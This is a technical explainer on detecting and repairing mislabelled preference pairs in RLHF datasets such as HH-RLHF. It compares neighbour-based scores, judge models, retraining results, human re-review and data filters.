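A label can also look suspicious because raters treated similar requests differently. *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, which Google researchers published in July 2026, turns this into a score. (The Shapley value is a way of dividing credit among contributors, and the method uses only its simplest term, the effect of one neighbour at a time.)

For each pair in HH-RLHF, the method finds the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the conversation with both replies and assigns a probability to the reply that the rater chose. It then does so again after reading one neighbour, with that neighbour's label, as a worked example. The average change over all 15 neighbours is

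$$e_i=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{j}\Big[\log P(\text{label}_i\mid\text{neighbour}_j,\text{pair}_i)-\log P(\text{label}_i\mid\text{pair}_i)\Big].$$

Some topics produce larger changes than others, so the method standardises each pair's $e$ using the mean and standard deviation of $e$ across the pair and its neighbours. It then flags the pairs whose final scores lie furthest from the median in either direction.

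A label gets a very low score when it seems ordinary at first but unlikely once the model is given information about how raters handled similar requests. Among low-scoring pairs, the label's typical probability falls from about 17% to 4%. High-scoring labels start out implausible, with a probability under 3%, and the information about similar requests makes them only somewhat more plausible.

A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compares each flagged pair with the neighbour that lowered its label's probability the most. In one flagged pair, a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving. The chosen reply suggests trying to drive first as a test. The rejected reply advises against driving if the user feels drunk and offers to call a car. In the neighbouring pair, a user asks for help cheating out of a drink-driving charge, and the rater correctly preferred a refusal. Gemini classified the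 flagged pair's label as wrong.

| | HH-RLHF training set | HH-RLHF test set |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 160,800 | 8,552 |
| Flagged pairs | 8,500 | 450 |
| Flagged pairs at fault, according to Gemini | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| Random pairs at fault, according to Gemini | 14.9% | 18.4% |
| Confirmed errors, including neighbours | 3,873 | 191 |

The 191 confirmed errors in the test set include faulty neighbours as well as errors among the 450 flagged pairs. Flagging about doubles the number of errors the judge finds per pair checked, but it misses most of the errors the same judge would find by checking every pair. If 18.4% of all test pairs are faulty, the test set contains roughly 1,570 errors, and about 140 of them are among the flagged pairs.

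The method uses a different score for HelpSteer2, whose ratings run from 0 to 4. It looks for top-rated answers that, when given to the model as examples, make other top-rated answers less likely. It then compares them with similar answers that scored below 2. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 4 of 70 comparisons in a random control and in 18 of 70 comparisons chosen by the method. In one of the latter, a student asked for studies about road-reporting systems. The answer scored 4 although its citations were apparently invented, while an answer to a similar request scored 1 with equally dubious statistics.

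Neighbours can expose inconsistent labels, but they help little when a whole neighbourhood is wrong. If every label on a topic favours the harmful answer, as in Puri and Prakash's reversed pairs, the examples support the wrong label equally for every pair on that topic. Subtracting the neighbourhood's mean removes this shared shift, so none of the pairs stands out.

Each pair's DPO loss is a simpler signal than the neighbour score and may rank bad labels slightly better. The researchers measured how often each signal ranked a confirmed contradiction above another pair, where guessing would give 0.5. The loss after 600 training steps reached 0.706 and the neighbour score reached 0.657, using similar amounts of computing. However, a developer has to start training on the bad labels to get this loss.

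### What "confirmed" means when judges disagree

Gemini confirmed the 191 errors, and no person checked them. "Confirmed" means that Gemini read two records with their labels and called at least one of the labels objectively wrong. Its instructions gave "Harmlessness > Helpfulness" as an example of how to decide. Raters in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF were instead asked which response was more helpful, so some of the labels Gemini called wrong may be correct answers to that question.

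The researchers also gave the flagged test pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini found an error in 38.4% of the comparisons, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. Any two judges agreed on 60–68% of the comparisons, and all three agreed on 48%. Two judges reporting errors at random, at the same rates as these models, would still agree on 53–57%, because most verdicts are "no error". The average agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is only about 0.2.

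The three judges must often be finding fault with different pairs. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* attributes their disagreement mainly to how strict each judge is, but the figures don't support that. If the judges ranked the pairs in the same order and differed only in their cutoffs, Gemini and Claude would disagree on about 13% of pairs, and the other combinations on fewer. The actual disagreement is 32–40%.

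At least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. Gemini had not flagged about 20 of the 118, so a second judge confirmed only about half of the 191 it originally flagged. The test set could therefore have 191, 118 or 38 confirmed errors, depending on how many judges must agree.

Some evidence suggests that agreement between judges is informative. When the researchers asked three other models which reply was better, the models disagreed with 35–39% of all test labels, 73–83% of the 191 and 87–95% of the 38. But they also disagreed with 53–61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared. The researchers acknowledge that the models may agree with the judges partly because they have similar preferences.

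They also tracked the confirmed training errors through a DPO run on the whole dataset. By step 1,200, the model ranked 71% of clean pairs the way they were labelled, but only 41% of the confirmed errors. The conflict was already visible at step 100, when the gradients of 56.7% of confirmed errors opposed the direction training was about to move the model. The figure was 37.0% for clean pairs and 44.9% for flagged pairs that Gemini had cleared, although the cleared pairs had almost the same loss as the confirmed errors. Gemini's verdicts therefore add information, beyond the loss, about which labels conflict with the rest. This still doesn't establish that those labels are wrong, because labels that reflect a minority opinion would conflict with the rest too.

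Three agreeing judges are probably enough to justify flipping a label like the one on the drink-driving pair. If the judges disagree, a developer should treat the label as disputed and ask a person.

### Retraining on repaired labels

The researchers tested whether the repairs helped by training Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of the HH-RLHF training set. The table's last column covers 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed.

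| Training set | Accuracy, original test labels | Accuracy, repaired test labels | Accuracy, reversed test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.45% | 69.18% | 69.0% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 69.57% | 71.8% |
| Nearly all flagged pairs deleted, no judge | 68.79% | 69.71% | 72.5% |
| Confirmed errors flipped, or deleted if both labels were faulty | 68.96% | 69.77% | 70.4% |

The best repaired version gained 0.5 to 0.6 points overall, which may overstate the benefit. A second run on the flipped version, with an older build of the training software, scored 68.55% on the original labels, only 0.1 points above the unchanged set. When the researchers resumed training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds per version, the average gain on the repaired test set was 0.15 points.

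The gain on the reversed labels looks larger at 3.5 points, but that is only five of the 142 pairs. It held up in the five-seed test, where every repaired run beat every unrepaired one and the average gain was 3.6 points. Gemini corrected both the training labels and these test labels, so part of the gain could come from the model learning Gemini's preferences. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the version that used no judge did at least as well on these test labels.

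One would expect small gains from such a limited repair, because the confirmed errors make up 2.4% of the training set, while Gemini's verdicts on random pairs imply that about 15% of the labels are wrong. These tests also measure only how the model ranks existing replies, so they don't show whether its own answers became safer.

### Asking people again

RLTHF directs human effort to the labels most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. Labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly are flipped automatically, and people label the next most doubtful pairs. The reward model then trains again on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the pairs it was most confident about.

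With human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. But Xu and colleagues took those "human" labels from the flipped dataset instead of having people review the pairs. Real reviewers would contradict the reward model more often and less predictably, so the method would probably save less human labelling. In a separate test that started with labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini, accuracy was still 75.7% after five rounds without any "human" labels, compared with 87.7% when each round added some. Retraining the reward model on its own output didn't supply information missing from GPT-4o mini's labels, and this result is likely to carry over to real reviewers.

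A real review should hide both the original label and the flag from reviewers, and mix in unflagged pairs. Otherwise reviewers know that someone suspects an error and may look for one. If each reviewer is independently wrong on 20% of pairs, a majority of three is wrong on about 10% and a majority of five on about 6%. But on the retirement question, one reviewer who calculates the interest is more useful than five who judge by tone.

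### What filters throw away

Deleting suspicious pairs is cheaper than reviewing them, but some are valuable. Rare prompts are at particular risk from neighbour-based methods. If no other prompt resembles a question about an obscure disease, its 15 nearest neighbours will be about something else, and a conflict with them means little. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* protects such prompts with a uniqueness score:

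$$1-\frac{\text{number of pairs that have this one as a neighbour}}{15}.$$

The researchers never delete a pair that scores above 0.9, meaning that it appears in at most one other pair's list of neighbours. This rule protected 2,409 training pairs, including 39 confirmed errors. The researchers didn't train a model without it, so its effect on performance is unknown.

Minority views are harder to protect, because a filter that looks for unusual labels is likely to flag them. In the medical record example from the previous section, 70% of raters want the identifying details removed. Deleting half of the dissenting labels raises the recorded majority to 82% and the fitted margin from 0.85 to 1.54. Flipping those labels instead raises the majority to 85% and the margin to 1.73. Neither Kong and colleagues nor the Google researchers report whose labels their methods remove. In a dataset that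 identifies its raters, such as Community Alignment, a developer could compare removal rates between groups before deleting any labels.

Filters can also discard pairs that are correctly labelled but difficult. Gao and colleagues argue for removing these pairs. They train models with DPO on half of the data and measure the loss on the other half, so no model scores a pair it trained on. Keeping only the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest loss, and training from easy pairs to difficult ones, raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%.

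They say the difficult pairs aren't mainly labelling errors, because flipping the hardest 40% didn't help. But flipping all of those labels could only have helped if most of them were wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping them all would make 70% wrong. They also ran the test on Argilla-7k, a small dataset known for its quality, rather than on UltraFeedback. Their experiment with model size is more convincing. The best share of Argilla-7k to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. A wrong label is wrong for a model of any size, so at least some of the difficult pairs probably contain something that only the larger model can learn.

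Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that difficult pairs can harm DPO but would keep them. They call a pair difficult when its two answers have nearly equal ratings. Their method trains with DPO on the other pairs first, then uses SFT on the chosen completions of 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs with a rating gap below 0.5. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate was 14.4%, against 9.4% for DPO and 8.9% for Gao and colleagues' filter. (Pang and colleagues used a different judge, which may be why the filter scores so much lower here than in its own paper.)

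The gain did not extend to Arena-Hard, another test of chat answers, where the win rate fell from DPO's 20.4% to 16.6%. Moving the cutoff to a gap of 1.5, so that SFT covered about half of the data, cut the length-controlled win rate to 3.8%.

The two papers can both be right, because a high loss and a small rating gap identify different pairs. Two answers to the financial question that match in style but differ in one calculation may have a large rating gap and still be hard for a small model to tell apart. When two answers are about equally good, SFT is a sensible choice because it does little harm if the label ranks them in the wrong order. It is a poor choice when both answers are bad, or when the ratings are close only because the judge missed a serious flaw.

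Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) build a similar filter into the DPO loss in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, removing the most ambiguous pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised the helpfulness score by 34.8% relative to DPO and lowered the harmlessness score by 21.0%. They present the results as consistent gains, so a lower harmlessness score presumably means less harm.

A filter that favours easy pairs is particularly risky for alignment data. Harmful advice that sounds competent is hard to distinguish from good advice, so the filter may remove the pairs from which a model would learn to tell them apart. Developers should check the deleted pairs by topic and test the trained model on subtle cases before relying on a higher average win rate.

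### Which failures each method can find

The table compares the kinds of evidence across the four ways a label can mislead training. Most entries are inferences from how the methods work.

| Evidence | Correct label that misfires | Random flip | Systematic label error | Wrong definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, after training on clean pairs | No | Yes, if the answers clearly differ | Only if the clean pairs avoid the bias | Only if the clean pairs follow a better rule |
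| Reward model trained on the same labels | No | Partly | No, and it may overrule correct labels | No |
| Outside reward model | No | Partly | If it doesn't share the bias | If it learned a better rule |
| Neighbouring records | No | Partly | Only where raters were inconsistent | No |
| Judge model | No | Partly | If it doesn't share the bias | If its instructions state a better rule |
| New human review | No | Yes, if reviewers are careful | If reviewers have the missing information | Only if they may question the rule |
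| Loss or rating gap | May remove some | May remove some | Rarely | No |

The column for correct labels is nearly empty because these methods detect labelling mistakes, which correctly labelled pairs don't have. Razin and colleagues' CHES filter suits those pairs better because it measures how a pair is likely to affect training. For systematic errors, searching the whole dataset for features that predict raters' choices is more promising than checking labels one at a time. Movva and colleagues found the Arena votes against refusals this way.

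Developers can test methods for finding bad labels on their own data by planting errors. They could start with a few thousand carefully checked pairs, flip 200 labels at random, change another 200 to favour the longer answer, and relabel 200 more according to a deliberately wrong rule. They could then count how many errors of each type a method finds and how many correct labels it flags, which would show which errors it can be trusted to repair.
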